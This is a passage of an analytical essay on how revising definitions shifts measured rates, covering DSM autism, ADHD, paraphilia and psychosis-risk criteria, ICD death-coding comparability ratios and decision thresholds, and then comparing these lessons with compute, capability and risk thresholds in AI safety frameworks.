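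The 33% figure for DSM-IV is about twice what the field trials forecast. If that figure is right, the wording would explain between a sixth and a third of the increase, rather than about a tenth, and other causes would still explain most of it.

Changing a single word can have a larger effect than any of these. *ADHD in DSM-5* describes a study of a large, representative sample of 18- and 19-year-olds, of whom 3.55% met the full criteria when the researchers required at least moderate impairment. Requiring severe impairment would have reduced the figure by about 60%, to 1.4%. Evidently, many people who meet the criteria are not far above the line, as one would expect if the condition has no natural boundary.

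None of the increases Aftab quotes is large enough to account for the rise in autism. The largest is 169%, for binge eating disorder, and even that could be due to chance. If adding Asperger's had made the autism criteria that much more inclusive, the autism rate would have risen about 2.7-fold, and something else would have had to multiply it by another six. DSM-IV may not even have been responsible for all of that 2.7-fold increase, because Frances's starting point of 1 in 2,500 seems to refer to the strict 1980 definition, and the 1987 criteria were already 50% more inclusive in the one study that compared the two.

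The manual may still have been responsible for more than a small part of the rise. Schools gave help to children with the diagnosis, many of whom could not have received it before 1994. The offer of help would have led to fewer diagnoses without the new category, and fewer parents would have sought a diagnosis if there had been no help. Because the effect of each cause depended on the other, there is no single correct way to divide the rise between them. The same is true of ADHD, since companies could market drugs for inattentive children more easily once the manual had a diagnosis for them. So Frances's tenth is best read as an estimate of the effect the wording would have had if nobody had changed their behaviour.

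### Autism under DSM-IV and DSM-5

In 2013, DSM-5 replaced Asperger's disorder, autistic disorder and a residual category called pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified (PDD-NOS) with a single autism spectrum disorder. Frances wrote in 2025 that this raised the autism rate further by blurring the boundary with social awkwardness. But he recalled in HuffPost that when the *New York Times* reported that the new criteria would sharply reduce autism rates, families worried about losing services and started a petition. He complained that the DSM-5 field trials had not taken the simple step of comparing rates under the two editions.

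Other researchers compared the two definitions. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reviewed children's health and school records in 2014 under both, and published the results in *Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years* and *Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 4 Years*. In *Design and Cohort Characteristics of the Social Spectrum Study*, research psychologists assessed 176 children whom doctors had referred to clinics.

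| Sample | Met DSM-IV criteria | Of these, also met DSM-5 | Met only DSM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-year-olds, from records | 4,658 | 4,236 (91%) | 262 |
| Four-year-olds, from records | 1,208 | 974 (81%) | 29 |
| Referred children, assessed in person | 98 | 65 (66%) | 0 |

In all three samples, DSM-5 covered fewer children than DSM-IV. Fabiano and Haslam's pooled estimate was also a decrease, of 15%. So Frances was probably wrong that the new definition is broader when applied as written. He could still be right that clinicians apply the idea of a spectrum more loosely than researchers do.

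The size of the fall varies because the samples contained different children. Among the referred children, 56 of the 61 with autistic disorder kept a diagnosis under DSM-5, as did four of the five with Asperger's, but only five of the 32 with PDD-NOS did. A sample with many PDD-NOS cases will therefore lose far more diagnoses than one with mostly autistic disorder. *Subtyping the Autism Spectrum Disorder*, which studied children with Asperger's or with autism but no intellectual disability, found that 97.3% still qualified, although it cites other studies in which only 50% to 75% did.

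The measured effect also depends on how people are assessed. Volkmar and Reichow (2013), in *Autism in DSM-5*, concluded that many people keep the diagnosis when assessors have specialised research instruments, but that the criteria work less well outside research or with only one source of information. The CDC's reviewers had only written records. Of the 4,498 eight-year-olds who counted as cases under DSM-5, 681 qualified because they already had an autism diagnosis, although their records did not describe enough of the required behaviour. Without these children, the DSM-5 total would have been 18% below the DSM-IV total instead of 3%. Some of them may have had symptoms that nobody recorded, so the true effect of the new wording is probably between 3% and 18%.

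Existing diagnoses can delay the effect of a stricter rule. Children diagnosed under the old criteria may keep the diagnosis, while children with the same symptoms who come to a clinic later may not get it. A committee that checks how many children have the diagnosis a year after tightening the definition could easily conclude that the change had little effect.

### Higher scores without any improvement

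Moving a boundary can also make patients seem to recover better when none of them has. Suppose five patients have outcome scores after treatment, where higher is better. Doctors classify three as mild cases, with scores of 90, 80 and 50, and two as severe, with scores of 40 and 20. The mild group averages 73.3 and the severe group averages 30.

A committee then revises the definition so that the patient with a score of 50 counts as severe:

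| | Mild group | Average | Severe group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old boundary | 90, 80, 50 | 73.3 | 40, 20 | 30 |
| New boundary | 90, 80 | 85 | 50, 40, 20 | 36.7 |

Both averages have gone up, although every patient has the same score as before. Statisticians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. It happens whenever the patient who moves scores below the average of the group they leave and above the average of the group they join. Here, the patient who moved was the worst case in the mild group and is now the best case in the severe group. The average for all five patients is 56 under either boundary, so a researcher who looked at everyone together would see no improvement.

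When Asperger's was added to the autism diagnoses, children with mild difficulties moved into the diagnosed group. They were probably doing worse than most children without a diagnosis and better than most who already had one, so the average outcome could have risen in both groups. A researcher who compared autistic people diagnosed in 1985 with those diagnosed in 2005 might then credit new therapies with an improvement that came from the wider definition. The therapies might also have helped, but comparing the averages can't show whether they did.

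Tightening a definition can produce a false decline in the same way. If the committee moved the patient with a score of 50 back to the mild group, both averages would fall, and critics might blame the revision for harming patients.

### Bridging studies and death statistics

The remedy is to classify the same cases under both rules, which is called a bridging study. For the five patients, moving the boundary changes the averages by exactly as much as they appeared to improve, so treatment had nothing to do with the apparent improvement. Statisticians who count causes of death have done bridging studies for decades.

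The United States began classifying deaths under the tenth revision of the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD-10) in 1999, after twenty years of using the ninth. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, measured the effect with a large sample of death certificates from 1996, each of which had a cause of death under both revisions. For each cause, they calculated a comparability ratio:

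C = (deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10) / (deaths assigned to it under ICD-9)

CDC's *Comparability ratio* gives a final ratio of 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia. For every 1,000 deaths that coders assigned to this category under ICD-9, they would assign about 697 under ICD-10. The number fell because ICD-10 changed how coders choose the underlying cause when a death certificate lists several conditions. Pneumonia often follows another illness, and ICD-10 lets coders treat it as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did. If a man with advanced cancer catches pneumonia and dies, coders are more likely to record cancer as the underlying cause under ICD-10.

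To compare years on either side of the change, a statistician multiplies the old figure by the ratio. Suppose a state counted 1,000 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and 750 in 1999. The raw count fell by 25%, but 1,000 deaths under the old rules correspond to about 697 under the new ones, so deaths from these causes rose by about 7.5%. For septicaemia (blood poisoning), the correction raises the old figure. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death* gives a ratio of 1.19, which turns the state's 317 deaths in 1998 into about 377.

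Most of the ratios in the CDC's table are close to 1, including 1.0022 for suicide and 0.9852 for heart disease. But the ratio for Alzheimer's disease is 1.5812, so a reader of the raw figures might have thought that deaths from it rose by more than half in one year. The revision changed thousands of codes, and it would have been hard to tell from reading them which few would badly distort a trend.

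A ratio shows only the net effect of a revision. In the autism figures for eight-year-olds, DSM-IV gave 1.04 times as many cases as DSM-5, although 422 children met only the old definition and 262 met only the new one. The choice of definition could decide which of these 684 children get help. A bridging study of a diagnosis should therefore report how many people gain the diagnosis and how many lose it, as the CDC's autism study did. Ratios for causes of death may also be wrong for particular age groups, sexes or races, because these groups die of different things.

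Death certificates are a fairly easy case for this method because coders apply fixed rules to a completed certificate, so they can classify it twice without changing its contents. Psychiatric records are harder to reclassify because psychiatrists gather evidence with a particular set of criteria in mind. If new criteria include a symptom that nobody used to ask about, old records won't show who had it. A better approach is to assess a new group of patients for everything that either version requires. Researchers could do this before a revision takes effect, while a committee can still change its mind. Even then, the study would measure only the effect of the wording when clinicians apply it carefully. It would not have predicted the effect of school services on autism diagnoses.

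### A checklist for changing a definition

Doctors outside psychiatry also revise disease definitions, often by widening them. *Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases*, by Doust, Vandvik and colleagues, lists questions for committees to answer before they make such a change. Frances was one of its 13 authors, who wrote it as a working group of the Guidelines International Network, an organisation for people who develop medical guidelines. The questions cover what exactly would change, how many people it would affect, why the change is proposed, how well the new definition predicts important outcomes, how consistently doctors can apply it, what its benefits and harms are, and how those balance.

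*A review of changes to the attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder age of onset* based its criticism of the DSM-5 change on this checklist. The table shows how little evidence the committee had.

| Question | What the committee had |
|---|---|
| What changes? | Symptoms must appear before age 12, not 7, and need not cause impairment by then |
| How many people are affected? | One study of 2,322 British twins |
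| Why change it? | Evidence that the cut-off at seven was arbitrary |
| Does it predict outcomes better? | Eleven studies with mixed results |
| Do clinicians apply it consistently? | Three studies of how reliably people report when symptoms began, none of agreement between clinicians |
| What are the benefits? | Two drug studies without a control group |
| What are the harms? | No study of harm from the new diagnosis |
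| Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | No adequate basis for an answer |

In the twin study, 66 children met the criteria with symptoms before age seven, and only two more qualified when the researchers extended the limit to 12. They estimated that the change would raise the share of children with ADHD by 0.1 percentage points. But they tested only the change of age. They had also followed the children since early childhood, while a clinician usually relies on what a parent or patient remembers. A mother's uncertainty about whether the problems began at six or at eight would have been a reason to withhold the diagnosis under the old rule, but not under the new one.

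The checklist's most useful feature is its coverage of benefits and harms for the people the new definition would reclassify. Studies of typical patients provide little evidence about them. A drug may help children with severe, early symptoms and do nothing for those whose milder symptoms appeared at ten, yet the average over both groups would still show a benefit. None of the outcome or treatment studies the ADHD committee used had separately examined children who would qualify only under the new rule.

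The eight-question checklist would probably not have prevented the surprises after 1994. A committee can use a field trial to estimate how many people a change will affect, but DSM-IV's task force did that, and its trial predicted a 15% increase for ADHD. The checklist doesn't cover what schools will offer children with the diagnosis or whether a company is about to launch a drug for it. A committee would have to ask school administrators and drug regulators about those.

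## Whether every kind of change needs the same evidence

Frances worried most about changes that would give more people a diagnosis. DSM-IV's evidence rule also applied to narrowing or deleting a diagnosis. As a result, an old diagnosis that could never have met the rule was about as hard to remove as a new one was to add.

### Old diagnoses and a new standard

Andrew Hinderliter, a linguist at the University of Illinois, raised this objection in an email to Frances that Psychiatric Times published. He wrote that a conservative approach keeps "the good and the bad alike" and provides no way to change the really bad parts. His main example was the paraphilias, the manual's section on unusual sexual interests. Frances had told him earlier that these diagnoses were probably in DSM-IV only because of history and inertia. Hinderliter replied that Frances's own rule was quite possibly the strongest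 source of inertia in half a century.

In the exchange published by Phillips and colleagues, Hinderliter pointed out that the manual's section on paraphilias listed cross-dressing alongside sexual interest in children. Cross-dressing was illegal in many parts of the United States in the 1950s, and he thought the manual still enforced the morality of that time. Some of the other diagnoses in the section had more serious consequences. Twenty states and the federal government could detain certain sex offenders after their sentences ended, but only if they had a mental disorder, and paraphilias were among the diagnoses most often used for this. The American Psychiatric Association had long opposed such detention, even though the diagnoses used to justify it came from the association's own manual.

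Hinderliter didn't trust the more adventurous approach of DSM-5 either. Its work group on paraphilias proposed a new "paraphilic coercive disorder", which would have made it easier to detain some rapists in this way. By his account, the two reports defending the proposal came from the treatment director of a detention centre and a prosecutor who handled such cases. Members of an association of forensic psychiatrists opposed it by 31 to 2 in an informal vote. The American Psychiatric Association eventually rejected the proposal.

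Frances found it persuasive that the task force should have relaxed its evidence requirement for problematic old diagnoses, and said the requirement had kept it from taking a stronger stand against overdiagnosis. But he knew of no widely agreed grounds for deleting any diagnosis. Clinicians were using these categories, and two of the most disputed, pedophilia and antisocial personality disorder, had more than a century of clinical tradition and substantial research behind them. He also told Hinderliter that researchers had studied many DSM-IV conditions too little to justify removing them.

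This last reply shows a flaw in the rule. If nobody studies a diagnosis, nobody will find evidence against it, so the least tested diagnoses are the hardest to remove, even though the same lack of research would have been enough to reject a new proposal.

A diagnosis's place in the manual is some evidence in its favour if a committee tested it before adding it, but almost none if it was only carried over from the previous edition. The remaining reason to keep a carried-over diagnosis is that removing it would cause disruption. That may be a good reason, but a committee can examine it directly by asking how many patients would lose treatment and how many studies would lose the definition they rely on.

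Frances acknowledged that the task force could have made every old diagnosis qualify again under the new standard. He thought this would have produced a slim and solid manual, but at a risk nobody could estimate. Hinderliter wanted groups that included lawyers, ethicists and historians to review only the most doubtful diagnoses. Frances agreed that psychiatry was unlikely to correct itself, because experts on a diagnosis never recommend its elimination, and he suggested that any deletions would need a kind of diagnostic "supreme court". If he was right about the experts, requiring the same evidence for every change would favor additions, because people will collect evidence to add a diagnosis but few will do so to delete one.

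For some diagnoses, more research wouldn't settle the matter. The American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from the DSM in the 1970s after a vote of its members, and Phillips expected questions about the paraphilias to depend on values too. He agreed with Frances that revision should generally be conservative, but thought the arguments for this were weaker for these diagnoses. Frances replied that he could see no obvious way to separate them from the "real" disorders, since people disagree about which are which.

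### Grades and narrower definitions

Charles Moser proposed rating each diagnosis by its evidence, as a middle course between keeping weak diagnoses and deleting them. His example was the system the US Preventive Services Task Force uses to grade medical interventions such as screening tests. In a letter printed in Psychiatric Times' *Solving The Problem Of Questionable Diagnoses Grandfathered Into DSM* (2011), he objected to Frances's advice to leave things alone when in doubt, because people with an inappropriate label can suffer a lot of harm in the meantime.

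Frances called the idea "clearly the right way to go" and wanted independent experts to assign the grades, but he also saw why it would be difficult. Depression is probably the best-studied diagnosis, but it would need several grades because some parts, such as the two-week minimum for milder cases, are much more controversial than others. A grade also couldn't settle whether antisocial personality disorder is an illness or just a set of undesirable behaviours. He thought grades would be most useful for the paraphilias, where they could show courts how weak the research was. Still, a law that requires a mental disorder for detention doesn't necessarily require a well-supported one, so a court could detain someone despite a low grade.

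DSM-5 dealt with part of the problem by narrowing the diagnoses. *Paraphilias in DSM 5* (2024) explains that the manual now separates paraphilias from paraphilic disorders and counts an unusual sexual interest as a disorder only when it causes distress or dysfunction. A man who cross-dresses without either does not have a disorder under this definition, but researchers can still study the interest.

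*DSM-5 and Paraphilic Disorders* (2014) points out that evaluators make these diagnoses largely in legal settings, and urges caution about any change that makes them easier to assign. The direction of a change matters here because a wrong diagnosis can cause someone to lose their freedom. A missed diagnosis can also do harm if the person goes on to commit another crime. A committee has to compare these harms to decide how much caution is right.

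### False alarms and misses

Decision theory offers a simple way to do this. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a doubtful case, and p is the probability that the patient really has, or will develop, the illness. If the doctor treats someone who didn't need it, this costs F more than leaving that person alone would have. If the doctor fails to treat someone who did need it, this costs M more than treating would have. The expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p)F if the doctor treats and pM if the doctor doesn't, so treatment is worthwhile when

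(1 − p)F < pM, which is the same as p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the doctor should treat when the illness is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a probability just over 10% is enough. If a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss, the probability has to be above 75%.

Frances raised much the same question when he told committees to consider whether missing a diagnosis or overdiagnosing it is more dangerous. But the decision to treat also depends on how common the illness is. If only one patient in ten has it, treatment can be a mistake even when a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm.

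M is only the part of the illness's harm that treatment would have prevented, so it is easy to overestimate. Frances made this point in Psychiatric Times about a new DSM-5 diagnosis for mild memory problems in old age. He argued that no effective treatment existed, so the label would create anxiety without helping even the people who were truly at risk of dementia. In that case M is zero, however terrible dementia is, and the formula requires a probability above 100%.

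The same formula applies to a change in a definition. When a committee widens a diagnosis, it chooses to act on a new group of people, and p is the share of that group who are true cases. Narrowing a diagnosis means choosing to stop acting on a group, which is right when p for that group is below the threshold. The formula itself favours neither direction. Any difference has to come from the harm from each kind of mistake, the burden of making the change, or how hard it would be to undo.

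### Attenuated psychosis syndrome

Pierre opposed the psychosis risk diagnosis, which was later renamed attenuated psychosis syndrome. Phillips wrote in 2012 that only a third of the young people with this label would go on to develop schizophrenia. Of every three people labelled, one would be a true case and two would be false alarms, so labelling them would be worthwhile only if a miss were more than twice as bad as a false alarm.

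More recent figures, which count any psychotic disorder, are mostly lower. A meta-analysis cited in *Clinical prediction model for transition to psychosis* found that 14% of people who met similar research criteria had become psychotic after one year, 25% after three years and an estimated 35% after ten. *Familial high-risk (FHR) for severe mental illness in clinical high-risk for psychosis* combined 93 studies with follow-ups of different lengths and found a rate of 18.7%. In *A Tale of Three Spectra*, 68 of 685 people (10%) became psychotic within two years. *Clinical and Functional Outcomes of Community-Recruited Individuals at Clinical High-Risk for Psychosis* reports that 14 of 116 people recruited from the community (12%) became psychotic.

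| Group | Share who developed psychosis | A miss must be worse than a false alarm by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips's figure in 2012 | 33% | 2.0 |
| Meta-analysis, one year | 14% | 6.1 |
| Meta-analysis, three years | 25% | 3.0 |
| Meta-analysis, ten years | 35% | 1.9 |
| 93 studies combined | 18.7% | 4.3 |
| 685 participants, two years | 10% | 9.1 |
| 116 people from the community | 12% | 7.3 |

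Phillips's third is therefore plausible only over a long period. The 93 studies also gave a four-year estimate of 36.7%, but its range of uncertainty runs from 2% to 94%, so it is hardly informative. The length of follow-up matters because someone who becomes psychotic in the eighth year counts as a false alarm in a two-year study. Whether a doctor should count that person as a true case depends on whether help given now would still make a difference eight years later.

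The criteria can identify people at higher risk even though the rates are low. In one study included in *Discriminative validity of Clinical High-Risk Status for Psychosis among help-seekers*, 89 of 303 people who met the criteria (29%) developed psychosis, compared with 3 of 135 (2%) who had sought help but didn't meet them. This large difference is evidence that the category is valid. But about seven in ten of the people who met the criteria had not developed psychosis, so a committee could accept the category as valid and still decide against giving doctors the label to use.

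A decision based on an average rate can also be wrong for some groups. Of the 116 people recruited from the community, 29 had both mild psychotic symptoms and certain disturbances of thinking. Six of these 29 (21%) became psychotic, compared with eight of the other 87 (9%). If labelling were worthwhile above a risk of 15%, a committee that looked only at the overall rate of 12% would label nobody, including the 29 whose rate was above the threshold. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so this result justifies studying the combination further but not yet using it.

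The rate of psychosis among people given the diagnosis would probably have fallen if it had gone into general use. Suppose the criteria pick out 90% of the people who will become psychotic and wrongly pick out 40% of everyone else. In a specialist clinic where 150 of every 1,000 patients will become psychotic, the criteria pick out 135 of those patients and 340 others, so 28% of the people labelled are true cases. In an ordinary practice where only 20 of every 1,000 will become psychotic, the criteria pick out 18 of those patients and 392 others, so only about 4% are true cases. The criteria are as accurate as before, but a miss would now have to be almost 22 times as bad as a false alarm for the diagnosis to be worth making.

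Values for M and F are harder to find than the rates, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a psychotic illness does 100 units of harm, that early treatment prevents one case in five, and that the label and treatment together do 5 units of harm to everyone who gets them. For a true case, early treatment then prevents 20 units of harm on average and the label and treatment do 5, so M is 15. F is 5, and the threshold is 25%, which happens to be the three-year rate in the meta-analysis. If treatment prevented one case in ten instead, M would be 5 and the threshold would rise to 50%, well above any of the rates in the table.

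The threshold also depends on the response. A check-up every few months does much less harm to a healthy person than an antipsychotic drug, so a doctor can reasonably offer it at a lower probability of illness. Frances preferred close monitoring to medication in doubtful cases, at least for bipolar disorder. But an official diagnosis doesn't determine the response, so doctors may prescribe drugs for a diagnosis that a committee approved on the assumption that they would monitor patients.

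DSM-5 listed attenuated psychosis syndrome as a condition for further study, which seems reasonable given how uncertain both the rates and the costs were. The listing gave researchers a common definition without presenting the syndrome to doctors as an established disorder. *Annual Research Review* reports that the approach has nevertheless had a big impact on clinical services in many countries. These services typically accept people from the age of 12, but most research participants have been adults, so the rates are a weak guide to what will happen to a 13-year-old.

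### The cost of changing the rule

So far the calculation has left out the harm done by the change itself. Suppose a revision prevents 2 units of harm a year, but introducing it does the equivalent of 6 units of harm, because doctors have to learn it and researchers can no longer compare old and new data. If the committee replaces it after two years, the revision has prevented 4 units and caused 6, for a net loss of 2. If it lasts five years, it prevents 10, for a net gain of 4. It breaks even after three years.

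A committee should consider how long a revision will last. An online manual with yearly updates could work well if each update covered a different diagnosis, but if the same criteria changed every year, the benefits might never outweigh the disruption.

The saving is usually uncertain. Suppose the revision is equally likely to save 5 units a year or to do 1 unit of harm a year, for an average saving of 2 units a year. Over five years, adopting it now will gain 19 units or lose 11, for an average gain of 4. If the committee cares only about averages, the uncertainty doesn't affect its decision until someone can act on it.

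Suppose a one-year study would reveal whether the revision works or does harm. The committee waits a year for the result. Half the time it learns that the revision works, adopts it, and gains 4 × 5 − 6 = 14 units over the remaining four years. The other half of the time it learns that the revision does harm and drops it, gaining nothing. The average gain is 7 units, 3 more than from adopting the revision immediately, so the study is worth doing if it costs less than 3 units.

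The result is different when the uncertainty is smaller or the study is slower:

| Possible saving per year | Adopt now | Adopt only after a favourable one-year study | Adopt only after a favourable three-year study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or −1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 or 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

All the figures are average net gains over five years, before paying for the study. In the bottom row, the revision helps either a little or a lot, and even the worse possibility is a net loss of only 1 unit. A study could prevent only that small loss, so the committee would lose more by waiting a year than it would gain from the information. In the top row, the information is very valuable, but three years is too long to wait for it.

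These examples assume that the study is always right and that the committee is neutral about risk. A committee that took "do no harm" seriously would give the possible loss of 11 units more weight than the average does, and would be willing to wait longer. It would worry less if it could easily undo a bad revision. In Frances's experience, additions are usually hard to undo. Committees have removed very few diagnoses, and clinicians object when a category they use disappears. This is a decent argument for requiring more evidence to add a diagnosis than to make a change that is easier to reverse. Deletions can also be hard to reverse, since patients may lose their treatment before a committee restores the diagnosis.

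Waiting is useful only if somebody is collecting the evidence. The calculation doesn't justify postponing a decision for years without arranging a study, which is roughly what happened to the old diagnoses that Hinderliter and Moser complained about. Nor does it justify holding back a change when the evidence is already good. Paul Appelbaum, who chaired the DSM Steering Committee, told Psychiatric News that under the old system, clearly warranted changes had to wait for the next revision of the whole manual. Michael First told the same publication that a lot happened scientifically in the 19-year gap between revisions. If the case for a change had been clear by 1995, patients would have waited 18 years for it, losing 36 units in the example to avoid a loss of 6 from introducing the change.

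A study done before a change won't predict every reaction to it, as the unexpected responses of schools and drug companies to DSM-IV showed. A committee that fears such reactions might do better to introduce the change in a few places first and see how people respond before extending it everywhere.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

Much of this argument gets lost when people just call a scheme conservative. In *A Warning Sign on the Road to DSM-V* (Psychiatric Times, 2009), Frances wrote that readers might reasonably wonder whether his strict guidelines for DSM-IV reflected a conservative bias. He meant a bias toward making few changes. But many of the proposals he opposed would have given more people a diagnosis, so opposing them also meant avoiding false alarms. In psychiatry, the word has mostly come to suggest both few changes and few false alarms.

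In AI safety, people who call a threshold conservative usually mean that it is precautionary. They will accept some false alarms to avoid misses. A psychiatrist and an AI researcher who both recommend being conservative may therefore be willing to accept opposite kinds of error.

Even within psychiatry, making few changes can conflict with avoiding false alarms. The DSM-IV rule kept the paraphilias, diagnoses that Hinderliter thought labelled healthy people as ill. Phillips suspected that the depression threshold of five symptoms for two weeks also covers too many people. Requiring six symptoms or four weeks would reduce false alarms, but it would also increase misses and make the manual less stable.

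"Strict" causes similar confusion. Strict diagnostic criteria are hard to meet, so fewer people get the diagnosis. A strict safety threshold is easy to reach, so more models get the extra safeguards. It is clearer to say which mistake a scheme tries to avoid, and to say separately how often it changes:

| | Rarely changed | Often changed |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids misses | A manual that keeps a low symptom count for decades | An AI developer that lowers its threshold after every worrying test |
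| Avoids false alarms | An AI developer that keeps a high threshold for years | A manual that narrows its definitions every year |

Frances's warning that small changes have unforeseen effects applies both to the strict developer that keeps lowering its threshold and to the lenient one whose threshold is stable but high. The lenient developer could therefore cite the warning as a reason to leave a dangerously high threshold where it is.

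## How AI danger thresholds are defined and tested

AI developers and regulators must choose what to measure before they can decide how much of it is dangerous. They can estimate the harm a model is likely to cause, test what it can do, or measure the computation used to train it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls the resulting limits risk, capability and compute thresholds. People ultimately care about harm, but it is the hardest of the three to measure, and computation is the easiest.

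### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which certain rules apply to a model. The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risk". Their providers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. An American executive order of 2023 set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and required less of developers, mainly reports to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

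Before training starts, developers can estimate how many operations it will take. A common rule of thumb is about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the European threshold.

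Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, points out that a compute threshold can miss small models with dangerous abilities and flag large, harmless ones. Like Koessler and colleagues, the Forum would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look.

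A compute threshold also goes out of date. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after three years developers could match a model trained today with 10²⁵ operations using an eighth as many. That would be a reason for lowering the threshold. But cheaper computing would also push many ordinary models over it, which would be a reason for raising it. Article 51 of the Act lets the European Commission change the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with improvements in algorithms and hardware, but the Commission would still have to decide which reason counts for more.

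Most safety frameworks use capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a deadly and contagious pathogen. Capability tests measure danger more directly than a count of training operations does, but they leave out how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled those people are, and how well society is prepared.

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

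### Why risk is hard to estimate

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are the better-founded kind. These thresholds set limits on deaths or economic damage, so a developer who uses one can't mistake a harmless ability for a dangerous one. They also measure different dangers in the same unit. Without a common unit, a developer may unknowingly set a cyber threshold that allows far more expected harm than its biological threshold. And a company that has stated in advance how much risk it will accept will find it harder, once a profitable model is ready, to decide that the risk is acceptable.

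The difficulty is producing the estimate. For biological weapons, a very simple version is

extra deaths per year = N × p × (u − 1) × D

Here N is the number of people who try each year, p is each person's chance of success without AI, and D is the number of deaths from a success. The uplift, u, is the factor by which an AI system multiplies a person's chance of success compared with the tools they already have. Suppose ten people try each year, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, a success kills 100,000 people, and a model multiplies the chance by 1.4. The model then adds 40 expected deaths a year. If the chance without AI is really 1 in a million, it adds 0.4. A company with a limit of ten expected deaths a year would hold the model back in the first case and release it in the second, even though the model and its uplift are the same.

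These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones to replace them. Aviation regulators rely on records of past failures and a good understanding of how planes fail. The Frontier Model Forum says that AI developers lack historical data, may face new kinds of failure, and can't easily model how a system will interact with the people and institutions around it. The Forum's members would have to meet any numerical limit, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulty of setting one. But Koessler and colleagues, who want risk thresholds to play a larger role eventually, give similar reasons for the difficulty. They add that a limit on estimated risk gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates.

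They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and look for the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to a catastrophe, not how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, because other obstacles may prevent the harm.

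A risk threshold can seem to change a lot when it has barely changed. American regulators used to limit three dangers of a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million each, but later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The new number is more than three times as high as each old one, but it allows about the same total risk.

Developers also have to decide what to compare a model with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, and a moving baseline of whatever is available now, including competitors' models. A company that keeps a fixed baseline may have to hold back a model that adds nothing to what competitors already offer. With a moving baseline, the danger can build up unnoticed, which the Forum calls "risk creep". If five models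 in a row each raise the risk by 10% over the one before, the total increase is 61%, even though each model stays within a 20% limit on new risk. The criteria for attention deficit disorder may have widened in the same way, through three revisions that each looked modest.

### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, shows how a capability threshold works in practice. The company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At Critical, it also needs safeguards during development.

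In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's hypothesis is that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory work, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. It therefore tests whether the model can supply that knowledge. Each step from the scenario to the safeguard depends on something nobody has established:

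| Step | OpenAI's choice | Unknown part of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | A novice creates a known biological threat | How many people would try, and what else would stop them |
| Capability | Help with laboratory skills and troubleshooting | Whether lack of these skills is the main obstacle |
| Test | Four sets of questions | Whether a model's right answers lead to a novice's success |
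| Judgement | Treat the model as High if its scores are near or above those of experts | Whether the danger rises at that score |
| Safeguard | Train the model to refuse, and block dangerous requests | How many determined attackers would get through |

OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each test. On three of the tests, this is roughly the 80th percentile of experts' scores. On the test of tacit knowledge, the threshold is the score a person would get by always choosing the experts' most common answer.

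| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous questions, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. The company therefore counts refusals as correct answers, which gives an upper limit on the model's knowledge. On the tacit-knowledge test, counting 16 refusals as correct moved Astra from well below the threshold to above it. With this adjustment, Astra passed three of the four thresholds instead of two, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution.

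The 80th percentile is a convention, like requiring five symptoms to diagnose depression. The virology figure comes from 36 experts, who averaged 22.1%, and the two protocol figures come from 19 and 12 experts. There is no evidence in these figures that a novice becomes dangerous when the model's score rises from 30% to 32%. OpenAI is also considering retiring two of the tests because models may have reached the highest scores the tests can measure, and a test that every new model passes can't show which of them is more dangerous.

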